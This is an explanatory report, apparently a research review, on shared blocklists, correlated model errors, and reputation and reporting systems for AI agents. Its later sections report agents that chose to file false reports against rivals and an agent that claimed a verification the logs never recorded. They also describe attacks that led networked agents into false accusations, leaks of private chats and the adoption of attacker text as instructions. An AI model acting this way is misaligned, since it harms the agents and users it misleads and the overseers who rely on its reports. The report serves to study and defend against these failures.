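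Blocking individuals is a poor defence against a server set up for harassment. One administrator told Gehl (*Fediverse Blocklists*, 2025) that someone with a cheap domain name and a cheap server could be sending racist abuse within 20 minutes. Shared lists let administrators block many such servers at once. The Nexus of Privacy's *Blocklists in the ActivityPub fediverse* says blocking a few hundred of the worst servers makes a "huge difference" to harassment, but gives no measurement.

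A server block also affects users who did nothing wrong. Hassan, Raman and colleagues (2021) collected data from 1,298 Pleroma servers between December 2020 and April 2021 for *Exploring Content Moderation in the Decentralised Web*. Of these servers, 15.5% had been blocked by at least one other server, and they had 86.2% of all the users. But most of the blocked servers lost contact with only a few others, since 86.8% of them had each been blocked by fewer than ten servers.

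Hassan and colleagues then estimated how many users of the blocked servers had posted harmful material. They used Google's Perspective, which scores text from 0 to 1 for qualities such as toxicity, profanity and sexual content. They classified a user as harmful if the user's posts averaged at least 0.8 on any of these. The blocked servers that had more than one user included about 1,620 users with public posts, and 95.8% of them fell below that level.

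This figure probably overstates the number of innocent users, because an average of 0.8 is very hard to reach. Someone who scored 0.95 on one post in five and 0.1 on the rest would average 0.27 and count as harmless, despite posting abuse regularly. With a threshold of 0.5, the harmless share falls to 86.4%, but this hypothetical user would still count as harmless. Perspective also scores only text, and Hassan and colleagues note that the sexual material on some of the most blocked servers was mostly images and video. Still, many users probably lost contact with other servers because of what others on their own server posted.

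Colglazier, TeBlunthuis and Shaw (2024), in *The Effects of Group Sanctions on Participation and Toxicity*, studied what happened after 214 server blocks in 2021 and 2022. They followed accounts that had replied to someone on the other server in the three months before the block. They matched each with a similar account that no block had affected and compared how the two changed.

| Accounts | Number | Posts per week by the median account, week before and week after | Matched accounts over the same period |
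|---|---|---|---|
| On blocked servers | 258 | 18.5, then 13 | 20.5, then 20.5 |
| On blocking servers | 150 | 17, then 13 | 15, then 13 |

Using a statistical model of the full period before and after each block, Colglazier and colleagues estimated that activity fell by about 21% on blocked servers, with no clear effect on the blocking servers. They detected no change in the toxicity of posts on either side. But they didn't measure how much abuse people on the blocking servers received, and stopping that abuse is usually the purpose of a block. They also excluded accounts that went through blocks on more than one day, which probably removed many users of the most notorious servers.

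Reversing a mistaken block may not fully repair the damage. When one Mastodon server blocks another, Mastodon deletes the connections between their users, who have to find and follow each other again after the block is lifted. One experienced fediverse user interviewed for *Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) said that a mistaken block caused "some temporary loss of communication" at most, and was far less risky than letting harassment through. That comparison may well be right, although the loss can continue after the block ends.

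### How list maintainers responded

People who made block lists on Twitter had already tried to reduce mistakes. Over a year of observation, Geiger saw them create an appeals board, require a second reviewer for new entries, record their reasons, and split one list into several because people disagreed about what deserved a block. Zhang and colleagues compared popular fediverse lists and tools and found that list maintainers had used similar methods.

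| List or directory | What puts a server on it | What users can check |
|---|---|---|
| CARIAD | Agreement among 51% of the major servers consulted, then a manual review | The general method |
| Seirdy Tier-0 | At least 15 of 27 source lists block it, though the maintainer can override this | Published evidence, but not which 27 lists |
| FediNuke | It is among the most severe and notorious cases in Tier-0 | Evidence that meets a stricter standard |
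| The Bad Space | At least two communities flagged it independently | Categories such as racism or transphobia |

Maintainers call the saved evidence behind an entry a "receipt". It lets an administrator check whether the reported behaviour happened and whether it would break their own server's rules. Most servers' own blocklists don't help administrators check this. Zhang and colleagues examined 1,807 Mastodon servers with at least ten active users and found that 364 published their blocklists. Of these, 169 gave reasons, or about one in eleven of all the servers examined.

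The tiers help because administrators want different amounts of protection. FediNuke covers the worst cases for those who want to block as little as possible, while Tier-0 protects more at the risk of blocking servers that some users would miss. Mastodon also lets a server limit another without cutting it off entirely.

Requiring several servers to agree guards against one administrator's grudge, but the result still depends on which servers the maintainer consults, and CARIAD drew on the largest. The fediverse user quoted above said its makers had openly stated that it would not protect Black, Asian or transgender communities, because that was not the philosophy of the top servers. A server that bullied such a community might never reach 51%, even if everyone who examined it agreed on the facts.

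The Bad Space, a shared block list, relied on communities that paid particular attention to harm against marginalised people. It was bitterly disputed in 2023. Some transgender users objected that it listed servers they used and considered safe, while supporters saw the list as overdue protection against racism and considered some of the attacks on it racist. The list's maintainers could correct an entry that rested on an outdated report. But if two communities knew a server's record and objected to how much its moderators tolerated, more evidence would not have satisfied people who were content with that server.

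Melder, Lerner and DeVito (2025) examine such disputes in *"A Blocklist is a Boundary"*, whose subtitle refers to tensions between community protection and mutual aid. Marginalised people may need protection from a server but also rely on friends who use it. Block Bot's moderators faced the same problem on a smaller scale when a transgender user was abusive. Blocking that person would protect others but could cut someone at high risk of suicide off from their main source of support.

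This checking takes work, mostly by volunteers. The non-profit IFTAS, which publishes CARIAD, also offered FediCheck, which automatically applied IFTAS's lists to a server. Four of the 12 people Zhang and colleagues interviewed mentioned using it, including the owner of a small server who had no time to update blocks by hand. In early 2025 IFTAS announced that it was closing most of its services, including FediCheck, because it could not find enough funding. Mastodon servers store their own blocks, so entries FediCheck had already added would probably stay in force with no one to review them.

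### Bluesky's lists and labels

Bluesky, a newer social network, makes blocks and blocklists public, so researchers can measure them directly instead of relying on interviews. In *Open or Blocked Skies?*, Sokoto, Balduf and colleagues (2026) analysed a complete copy of the network from April 2025, with 34 million users. They found that users had made 119 million blocks individually. Subscriptions to shared lists had created another 16 billion, although only 2.5% of users subscribed to any.

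A few people controlled most of this blocking. There were 39,589 blocklists, but more than half had no subscribers. The 100 most popular accounted for 66.3% of subscribers and belonged to 79 people. The largest had 379,036 subscribers, and anyone its owner added would immediately be blocked for all of them, without their approval. By comparison, the account with the most individual blocks, belonging to a journalist known for controversial writing about transgender issues, had 78,655.

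Sokoto and colleagues found signs of mistaken entries but no reliable way to count them. Nearly a third of listed users had no posts in the study's copy of the network, including some on lists meant to prevent spam. These entries may be mistakes, but some of the users may have deleted their posts or annoyed people by following thousands of strangers. Users with little or harmless activity have also complained of being listed by mistake.

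Listed users were much more active than users whom nobody had blocked, and they scored higher for toxicity. However, a user's toxicity score in the study is that of their most toxic post, so people who post a lot tend to score higher even if they are no ruder on average. Being listed didn't silence people, and their popularity and activity could even rise afterwards, whereas Colglazier and colleagues saw activity fall after server blocks. This may be because a Bluesky list affects only its subscribers, many of whom had never talked to the listed person, while Colglazier and colleagues selected accounts that had already replied to people on the other server.

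Bluesky also lets anyone run a labelling service, which attaches descriptions such as "hate speech" to posts or accounts. Users can decide whether to hide material with a given label. The study recorded 307 active services and 34.5 million labels from the community, compared with 12.3 million from Bluesky's official services. Labels leave readers more choice than blocklists do, because two people can accept the same label and respond to it differently, but the service still decides what counts as hate speech.

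### Mistakes and differences of values

Some disputed entries contain factual mistakes. Nobody seriously thought that KFC harassed people for Gamergate, and anyone could have corrected the error by looking at its account. Other disputes persist even when everyone has the same evidence. On Mastodon, 40 of the 169 servers that gave reasons for blocking cited Facebook or its owner, Meta. One administrator may block Meta because it is a large company that profits from personal data, and another may stay connected because users have friends there, without either necessarily having misunderstood anything.

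Pooling more independent reports can help settle a question of fact, but when reporters disagree about values, it only gives a better estimate of which view is most common among them. A subscriber with a minority view still gets a verdict that is wrong for them, however many people contribute.

A shared verdict can hide disagreement about the reasons for it. Suppose one community flags a server for allowing nudity and another flags it for carrying advertising. A rule that requires two communities to agree will list the server, although each complaint has only one supporter. A third community that objects to neither then blocks the server too. If the list published the two reasons separately, that community could ignore both.

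Gehl argues that this loss of information is a general problem with lists, because they don't include their selection criteria. Lists also reduce every case to "on" or "off". A later reader cannot tell a disputed moral judgement from a report of spam unless the operator kept the reason. Bluesky's data also suggest that lists apply different standards. Sokoto and colleagues trained one model to predict whether anyone would block a user, and others to predict whether a user would be on a particular list. The models for particular lists were much more accurate, as one would expect if each list had its own criteria.

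Agents will differ in their values because they work for different principals, the people or organisations they act for. For example, a tool might transcribe recordings by sending them to an outside company. Eighty agents working for marketing firms rate it good because it is fast and accurate, while twenty working for clinics rate it unacceptable because their patients' recordings must not leave the building. Every rating is honest and correct for that agent's principal, but a trust score of 80% could lead another clinic's agent to use the tool. If the reputation service instead blocked any tool that a fifth of its users rejected, the marketing firms would lose a tool that suited them.

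The service could avoid this by recording that the tool sends audio to an outside company and letting each agent apply its principal's rules. This is harder when the description requires judgement, such as whether a sales message is "manipulative". Principals may also have opposing interests. A shop's agent might report a price-comparison agent as abusive for sending thousands of requests, while the shoppers who use it would call it helpful.

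Agents built on the same language model could make such differences hard to see. If their principals gave no instructions about manipulative sales messages, a thousand agents might all apply the model's own standard. The service would then record near-unanimous agreement even though nobody had asked the principals.

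## Experiments with AI agents that report on one another

Agents built on the same language model tend to make the same mistakes. Mixing models would help if different models made different mistakes, and several researchers have measured whether they do. Others have run experiments in which agents, some of them dishonest, rate, report and accuse one another.

### How often different models make the same mistake

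*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often pairs of models chose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. It counted only questions that both models got wrong, because accurate models often agree simply by being right. Among 71 models on 14,042 questions, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. Among 349 models on a second set of questions, most of which had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

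Random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. But shared mistakes mislead a subscriber that counts votes, whatever causes those mistakes. Kim and colleagues illustrated this with simulated employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 employers ranked applicants independently at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants were presumably unsuitable, so the 20% isn't an error rate. Still, agents running on many different models could all block a harmless tool in the same way.

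The nine AI judges whose votes were worth about two independent ones came from seven companies. Kohli found that when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges of the same accuracy. The three pairs with the most similar errors each combined models from two different companies. A panel with one model per company was worth only 1.93 independent votes, and asking the judges to reason step by step increased the correlation between their errors. The judges had to decide how one sentence relates to another, which people often disagree about, but even on questions where at least 80% of people gave the same answer, the nine judges were worth only 2.67 independent votes.

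Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that separates coincidence from shared causes. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation r, then the probability that both are wrong is

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is how often errors would coincide if they were independent, and the second is the excess due to correlation. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 openly available models judge true and false claims, and for this comparison read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second way of reading the verdicts, mixed pairs again had a lower correlation but accepted slightly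 more false claims together than same-family pairs did.

Blocklists might gain more from mixing models, because when errors are rare, nearly all shared errors come from correlation. In the earlier example, each detector wrongly flags 2% of 9,900 harmless tools. If two detectors' errors were independent, both would flag about four of the same tools. The number rises to 74 for a matched pair, with a correlation of 0.36, and to 54 for a mixed pair, with a correlation of 0.26. The mixed pair still makes about 14 times as many shared errors as an independent pair would.

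The correlation also depends heavily on the task. Claude and Gemini had the most similar errors of any pair in Kohli's panel, with a correlation of 0.60. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), in which three models forecast the answers to 568 questions, found a correlation of 0.74 for the same pair. But *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), which scored ten models' deviations on 62 tasks, found only 0.12 for the pair, while another group of models had an average correlation of 0.90. Forecasting probably exaggerates the similarity, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. An operator can't rely on one published correlation for a pair of models, and would have to measure the correlation on tools like those the operator lists.

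### How Cairn turns ratings into a score

Cairn, the service that scores tools for agents, uses a formula designed to limit the effect of any one rating. Each rating has a score s from 0 (harmful) to 1 (flawless) and a weight w, which is 1 if the agent used the tool and 0.5 if it only inspected it. Cairn keeps two totals for each tool, α for good evidence and β for bad, and both start at 1. A rating adds ws to α and w(1 − s) to β. Between ratings, the part of each total above 1 halves every three days. Cairn then calculates:

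- the average, μ = α / (α + β)
- the amount of evidence, n = α + β − 2
- the confidence, c = n / (n + 3)
- the published score, cμ + (1 − c) × 0.5

Suppose a new tool gets a single rating of 0 with full weight. Then α stays at 1 and β rises to 2, so the average is 1/3. One unit of evidence gives a confidence of 1/4. The published score is 1/4 × 1/3 + 3/4 × 1/2, or 0.458, only slightly below the 0.5 of an unrated tool. After three days without another rating, the score is back up to 0.486. Five such ratings in quick succession would lower it to 0.28.

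This rapid forgetting reduces the effect of old mistakes, but it also means that a long good record offers little protection against false ratings. By the same formulas, a tool that gets one perfect rating a day never scores above 0.72, and five false ratings of 0 in a single day would push its score below 0.5.

### What happened when some raters lied

Chard and colleagues tested the formula in a simulation where agents repeatedly chose another agent, gave it a task and rated the result. They replaced the 3 in the confidence formula with 5, which makes scores move more slowly than on the live service, and averaged the results of 100 runs. Scripts controlled every agent. For example, honest agents always rated accurately, and slanderers rated everyone 0.

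Slander caused almost no false positives as long as slanderers were a clear minority. As the slanderers' share approached half of the agents, nearly all the honest agents ended up with bad scores, much as the theory of majority thresholds predicts. The low error rate before that point is a best case, because the honest agents recognised every right and wrong answer. Honest raters that shared a blind spot would unintentionally act as additional slanderers.

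The accuracy of the scores also depended on how agents used them. Chard and colleagues measured how well the scores identified agents that always answered wrongly, using F1, which is 1 when a test identifies all of these agents and no others. F1 was 1.00 when agents chose partners at random, 0.94 when they favoured partners in proportion to their scores, and 0.07 when they refused anyone who scored below 0.5 or had too little evidence.

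The strict filter caused an evidence trap. It may still have protected the agents that applied it, because they stopped calling the liars. But without new ratings, low scores drift back towards 0.5, so other users of the service would get little warning.

### Failures are harder to find

On the live service, agents can also search for tools by describing a task. Chard and colleagues took 894 tasks from Cairn's records, which covered 218 tools and data sources, and checked whether the search returned the one the agent had used. It appeared among the first five results 65% of the time. The rate was 34% for tools with mostly bad ratings and 72% for the rest, because reports of failures resemble task descriptions less closely than reports of successes do.

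A search can therefore miss the tools an agent needs a warning about, and Chard and colleagues advise against treating a missing result as a sign of safety. Looking up a tool by name avoids this problem because Cairn then always returns the score.

They also used Cairn to rate the 5,000 most active commenters on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. A language model rated three comments by each, and the results had almost no correlation with the commenters' popularity on the site (0.02). A second model rated 3,306 of the comments and largely agreed with the first, with a correlation of 0.85. But there was no independent record of which commenters were trustworthy, and two models can agree because they share a mistake. Cairn's plug-in for the coding agent Claude Code raises the same concern. It uses a small judge model to rate tool calls automatically, and many users may run the same judge.

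### Models that chose to file false reports

Scripts determined who lied in Cairn's simulation. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, left that choice to language models. They created three competitive games of 15 rounds each:

- Marketing agents write posts for products and compete for the votes of simulated users.
- Chatbot services answer the same request, and simulated users choose the better answer.
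- Fishing companies share a lake whose stock can collapse if they take too much.

Each game had rules adapted from real policies, such as a ban on deceptive advertising, and agents could report violations. Half the agents were bad. In the main version, Ye and Steinhardt made them by training a model further on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the games or to reporting. They trained the good agents on good advice and secure code. In other versions, the bad agents' instructions told them to win at all costs, hinted that they could abuse the reports, or explicitly told them to.

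In the marketing and chatbot games, a much larger share of the specially trained bad agents' reports were false, and some of these agents reasoned explicitly about eliminating competitors. When any report led to removal, good agents were removed nearly as fast as bad ones. But in the fishing game, the same bad agents reported mostly real violations. Ye and Steinhardt's explanation is that removing any rival helps a marketing agent, whereas a fishing company gains most by removing whoever is overfishing. This fits the results, although agents instructed to win at all costs filed many false reports in the fishing game too.

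More training on the bad data led to more false reports, but adding competitors made no clear difference. Some reports counted as false may have been true, because the language model used to identify rule violations tended to miss them, according to checks by a stronger model.

### Five ways of acting on reports

Ye and Steinhardt then compared five mechanisms for deciding whom to remove:

1. Naive removes every agent that anyone reports.
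2. Checked asks a small language model to examine the reported agent's recent actions, and removes the agent only if the model confirms a violation.
3. Backfire does the same, but removes the reporter if the model rejects the report.
4. RepVote gives each reporter a reputation and runs the check only when the reputations behind the reports against an agent add up to at least 2/3.
5. EscRepVote works like RepVote, but each further false report costs the reporter more than the one before.

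Under RepVote, a reporter with v confirmed and f rejected reports has a reputation of

(2 + v) / (3 + v + f)

A new reporter starts at 2/3, which is just enough to trigger a check. One rejected report lowers its reputation to 1/2, so its next accusation needs a second report behind it. But the formula is open to reputation laundering, because a reporter with ten confirmed and ten rejected reports still has 0.52. EscRepVote therefore uses

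(2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f))

where k sets the severity. With k = 3, the same reporter falls to 0.07.

To compare the mechanisms, Ye and Steinhardt plotted the share of bad agents removed against the share of good agents removed as each game went on. They divided the area under this curve by the area that random removal would give, so a score of 1 means a mechanism did no better than chance. The table covers six of their twelve settings.

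| Mechanism | Marketing, trained | Chatbot, trained | Fishing, trained | Marketing, ordered | Chatbot, ordered | Fishing, ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 1.34 | 1.36 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 3.00 | 6.83 | 2.45 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.63 | 1.62 | 1.56 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.94 | 1.83 | 2.23 |

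("Trained" means that the bad agents had extra training on bad data, and "ordered" that their instructions told them to abuse the reports.)

No mechanism performed best in every experiment. Backfire did best when bad agents lied constantly, because each rejected lie removed the agent that told it. But it also removed honest agents that made a mistake or whose correct report the small model wrongly rejected. In the chatbot game with specially trained agents, it did worse than removing agents at random. In the marketing game with agents that were only told to win, it removed about as many bad agents as EscRepVote but roughly twice as many good ones.

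EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings, which makes it the safest choice for an operator that doesn't know what kind of attacker to expect. But the measure rewards the accuracy of removals more than their number, so a mechanism can score well while leaving many bad agents in place.

EscRepVote could also penalize honest reporters in the long run. With k = 3, an agent with 50 confirmed reports and five rejected ones has a reputation of 0.53, lower than a newcomer's 0.67, so it would gain influence by starting again under a new name. Fifteen rounds are too few for this to matter, but a permanent registry would have to let old mistakes expire or count them as a proportion of all reports.

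All the mechanisms except Naive rely on a model to examine what the accused agent did. This outside evidence probably explains why they could still work when half the agents were bad, whereas Cairn's scores could not. None of the bad agents tried to deceive the model directly, though a capable attacker might.

### Checking the report as well as the reporter

An agent with a good record can still send a dishonest report. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines several agents' answers to a question. The system weights each agent by its record, but also checks the current answer for errors and signs of manipulation. It also limits the combined weight of agents that run on the same model, so that copies of one model can't outvote all the other agents.

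In the attack tests, three of ten agents were malicious. MiniRep solved 62.0% of difficult mathematics problems, compared with 54.4% for the best alternative. On programming tasks it led by only 0.2 percentage points, and on classifying emotions it scored higher on one measure and lower on another. Its lead in mathematics was almost the same without an attack (66.8% compared with 59.3%). The system therefore seems to be better at choosing correct mathematical answers in general, rather than especially good at resisting attackers.

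The main comparison tested whole systems, so it doesn't show how much the limit on copies contributed. Enforcing that limit requires knowing which model each agent runs on. A managed registry might have this information, but in an open one, agents' owners could lie about it.

### How one false statement spreads through a team

Agents that work together may repeat a claim without filing a formal report. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted a single error in teams built with six popular frameworks and tracked which agents relied on it. They gave the first agent instructions containing an outdated notice that a data source had moved. The error reached every agent in five of the six frameworks, even in some teams that included a reviewer.

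In teams organised around a coordinator, an error planted in the coordinator reached 100% of the agents in both frameworks tested. An error planted in an ordinary member reached only 10% in one framework and 16% in the other. A popular threat feed is in a position much like the coordinator's.

Xie and colleagues also fitted a model of the spread. In each round, an agent has a probability β of adopting the error from any one agent that it reads and already holds it, and errors fade at a rate δ. If every agent reads d others, the error initially grows when

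βd > δ

The agents adopted errors readily and almost never dropped them. The best-fitting values of β ranged from 0.37 to 0.92, while δ was never above 0.025.

These results are partly due to the error being in the agents' own instructions, which agents are supposed to follow. In a separate test, Xie and colleagues inserted a false claim as an ordinary message. Stated plainly, the claim hardly ever affected the final result, except in one combination of framework and task, where it did so 47% of the time. In five of the six frameworks, it succeeded at least 85% of the time when presented as company policy and at least 77% of the time when presented as an urgent fix for a nonexistent security flaw. In the sixth, CrewAI, these two versions succeeded less often, in about a third to a half of the runs.

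Real entries in a threat feed look much like that fake security notice because they are urgent, appear to come from an authority, and are meant to change what the agent does.

As a defence, Xie and colleagues added software that split messages into individual claims, tracked where each came from and blocked those that contradicted confirmed facts. It kept the error out of the final result in 89% to 94% of runs, depending on the setting, compared with 32% when agents reviewed their own messages. Detecting errors without blocking them had almost no effect. The software checked claims against a knowledge base the researchers had built, which an operator judging an unfamiliar tool would rarely have.

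### A false accusation on a live platform

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes the most realistic test, in which testers attacked a network of more than 100 agents on an internal Microsoft platform. The agents ran on several OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5-class, and each acted for a human user. They had been posting, trading and voting on one another's contributions for weeks, and a low reputation restricted the tools an agent could use.

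In one test, the attacker manipulated an agent into posting a false claim that another agent was behaving suspiciously. The attacker then prompted a few more agents to vote for the post and add made-up support. The thread grew to 299 comments from 42 agents, and the agent that posted the accusation wrote 108 of those comments. Other agents invented further details, such as a claim that the accused agent had been "probing for access permissions". One agent called the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt", and its comment received more downvotes than upvotes.

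An agent reading the thread later would have seen what looked like dozens of witnesses, although every comment traced back to one false claim. The invented details made the repetitions look like separate observations, so merging identical reports, as MoltThreats does, would not have caught them. Microsoft Research did not report how many of the 42 agents the attacker had prompted, or whether the accused agent lost access to any tools.

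Another test exploited the agents' caution. The attacker registered three identities with official-sounding names. Each contacted the same agent about an invented audit and suggested confirming it with the other two, so an agent that followed this advice was still relying on the attacker. Many agents complied. One named five agents it had exchanged private messages with and summarised the conversations, and another added the attacker's text to its own permanent instructions. A third claimed to have completed the verification, but the system logs contained no record of it.

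Agents could also obscure the origin of a message when they relayed it. When the attacker asked one agent to collect information from another, the first agent rewrote the request in its own friendlier words, and nothing in the new version pointed to the attacker. Agents also passed invented security alerts to their human users.

Some agents resisted the attacks. One refused the fake auditors, saying that "a chorus is not a credential". Another wrote a set of privacy principles that became one of the platform's top posts, and other agents later echoed its language when they refused attacks that had worked before. Microsoft Research sees this as a norm spreading through the network, although the agents' growing experience of attacks may also have helped. The norm spread much as the false accusation had, through a popular post that other agents repeated, so the same process can help a network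 or harm it. The tests didn't measure whether warier agents also rejected true warnings.

The testers were looking for attacks that worked, and they published striking examples without success rates. The examples show that such failures can happen among agents with established reputations, but not how often. Testing a true accusation as well would have been especially useful, because it could have shown whether the agents distinguished true accusations from false ones.

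### Scripts, simulated markets and older models

Dishonesty is easier to recognise in simulated markets than it usually is. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o agents bought and sold goods of high or low quality. Sellers misdescribed their goods when ratings were the only restraint, and did so less when they could stake money that a deceived buyer could claim. But each buyer learned the true quality immediately after the purchase, so it could rate the seller accurately. By contrast, an agent that uses a tool which secretly copies its passwords may notice nothing and give the tool a good rating.

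The game also affects how much agents lie. Ye and Steinhardt limited the total reward, so one agent could gain only if another lost. Two agents rating a weather service usually have no reason to harm each other, so false reports might be much rarer among them. Tool developers who run their own agents are more like the rivals in the marketing game.

Newer models could change the results in either direction. In the song experiment by Hashemi and colleagues, more capable models followed the crowd less, which suggests that fewer agents might repeat an accusation like the one at Microsoft. But Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models make more of the same mistakes as one another. A network of better models might therefore resist a planted rumour but still block a harmless tool because every agent misjudged it in the same way. Both studies compared models that have since been replaced,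 so neither trend is a safe guide to how current agents would behave.

None of these experiments planted a false report about a harmless tool in a working service and counted how many agents stopped using it. The closest equivalents are the tests on antivirus scanners and mail servers, where the subscribers were not language models.

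## Observations of reputation systems that AI agents already use

Since January 2026, AI agents have had a public reputation system based on ERC-8004, a proposed standard for agent registries on Ethereum and similar blockchains, which are public ledgers kept jointly by many computers. Anyone can add an entry for a small fee, and nobody can delete one, so researchers can read every rating, even those that reviewers later withdrew. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the ratings on three blockchains and concluded that agents can't yet rely on the scores.

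### Three registries

Authors from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase proposed ERC-8004 in August 2025, according to Singh (2026). It defines three registries:

- The identity registry gives each agent a number and links it to a file that describes the agent and how to contact it.
- The reputation registry stores ratings of agents.
- The validation registry would store the results of independent checks on an agent's work, for example by someone who runs the same job again.

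The validation registry is meant for high-stakes work, but Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed deployment of it on the three main networks by mid-May. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) likewise covers only identities and ratings. Each number in the identity registry is a token that its owner can transfer. Ratings are attached to that number, so someone could buy a good record instead of earning it.

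According to QuickNode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* (2026), a feedback record contains the agent's number, the address of the reviewer's wallet (an account controlled by a secret key), a value, and the value's number of decimal places. It can also include two tags that describe what the value measures, the address of the service, and a link to a longer report. For example, a value of 9950 with two decimal places and the tag "quality" means a quality score of 99.5. The reviewer can withdraw a record, which then no longer counts but stays visible. The rated agent can attach a reply but can't remove anything.

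The first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) required an agent to authorise a client before the client could rate it. A later draft (Ethereum, *ERC-8004*) kept this rule and limited scores to between 0 and 100. The deployed version has neither restriction and only forbids an agent's owner or operators from rating it. Authorisation would have stopped strangers from slandering an agent, but the agent could still have authorised its own fake clients to praise it.

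### What the registries contained by May 2026

Xiong and colleagues collected all registrations and ratings from the launch until 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings with no evidence of an interaction | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
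| Reviewers flagged as Sybil | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Median cost of moving a score across 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Rated agents left with no ratings after removal of flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Most registered agents are placeholders, and 49,187 of them share the same description of a trading agent. OB-David's *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* reports that about 95% of agents on Ethereum had not received a rating by 9 June. It also reports that registered agents rarely rated one another and that ordinary accounts filed most of the ratings. Software can operate ordinary accounts too, so this doesn't establish how many reviewers were people.

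Xiong and colleagues set four conditions for a usable score. Ratings must be on comparable scales, a few bad ratings must not be able to move the score by an arbitrary amount, each rating must come from a real interaction, and manipulation must cost more than it can earn. They concluded that the reputation registry met none of these conditions.

### Ratings that measure different things

Reviewers can put any kind of number in the value field. On Base, 730 of the 764 values above 100 were revenue figures. The tag "reachable" is supposed to take 1 for yes and 0 for no. If an agent has three quality ratings of 95 and two correct reports that it is reachable, its plain average is (95 + 95 + 95 + 1 + 1) / 5, or 57.4. The two favourable reports lower the agent's score as much as two dishonest quality ratings of 1 would.

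A subscriber can ask for ratings with a particular tag, but reviewers don't use tags consistently. The 19 values tagged "review" on Ethereum had a median of 4, and a quarter of them were 86 or higher. Some reviewers were evidently scoring out of 5 and others out of 100.

### One extreme value against 1,552 ratings

The registry's own summary function returns a plain mean, and the value field accepts numbers as large as 10³⁸, positive or negative, so one extreme rating can outweigh all the others. The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 ratings that averaged 99.9, for a total of 155,044.8. One new rating of −155,044.8 would bring its mean to zero. Further honest ratings would hardly protect the agent, because the attacker could enter a larger negative number.

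Limiting values to between 0 and 100 would make this agent much harder to attack. An attacker would then need 171 ratings of 0 to pull its mean below 90, although these would cost only 46 cents in total at the median fee on Base. But few agents have nearly as many ratings as this one. Rated agents average 4.3 ratings on Base and 2.0 on Ethereum. Xiong and colleagues calculated that, even with limited values, one extra rating of 100 would lift the median agent to a threshold of 90 on each of the three blockchains.

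Xiong and colleagues looked at payments to agents on Base to judge whether an attack would be profitable. Among the agents whose payments they could trace, the median had received $0.70 in total, or 259 times the cost of one rating. That figure measures an agent's past income rather than an attacker's potential gain, and it omits payments through shared wallets. The small amount also suggests that not much money depended on these scores yet. They did not study whether anyone had lost money through a manipulated score.

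### Ratings without customers

Ratings can link to proof of payment or a record of the task, but almost none do. Missing evidence doesn't prove that no job took place, since linking to it is optional and some services may be free. Xiong and colleagues therefore checked the reviewers' payment histories on Base. Only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent the kind of transfer used by x402, a protocol that lets programs pay for each request. Some of the others may have paid in another way or from a different wallet.

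Of the 28,592 rated agents on Base, 11,800 had no registration file when the study ended. Customers could not have used the registry to find out how to contact these agents, so scripts probably rated many of them just because they were listed.

### Reviewers who share a first funder

The Sybil figures come from a test of where reviewers got their money. A new wallet is empty, and its owner needs a little of the blockchain's currency to pay the fee for a rating. Xiong and colleagues used this as follows:

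1. They found the account that first sent currency to each reviewer's wallet.
2. They looked up who had first funded that account, and continued back to the earliest funder.
3. They flagged reviewers whose money led back to the same earliest funder, including funders that had used the same address on different blockchains.

Some of the groups they found are hard to explain as separate customers. On BNB Smart Chain, one funder funded 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 ratings, about three-quarters of the chain's total, and 73% of those ratings were exactly 70. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and all but one then made no further transactions. A monitoring service that honestly checks agents on a schedule might produce the pattern on BNB Smart Chain, but its 20 wallets would still be a single source of ratings.

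The test can also flag innocent reviewers. Many people get their first cryptocurrency from an exchange, which may pay thousands of customers from the same account. Xiong and colleagues excluded funders that were smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain), but they don't mention excluding exchanges' ordinary accounts. A company that gives new users a small starting balance would also make those users look like one group. Tracing the money back through several funders increases this risk because more wallets lead to the same source.

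Excluding smart contracts can also make the test miss connections between wallets. The operator of the 80 wallets on Base had funded them through a contract, so the test would have missed their connection. Xiong and colleagues found it by tracing the transactions separately.

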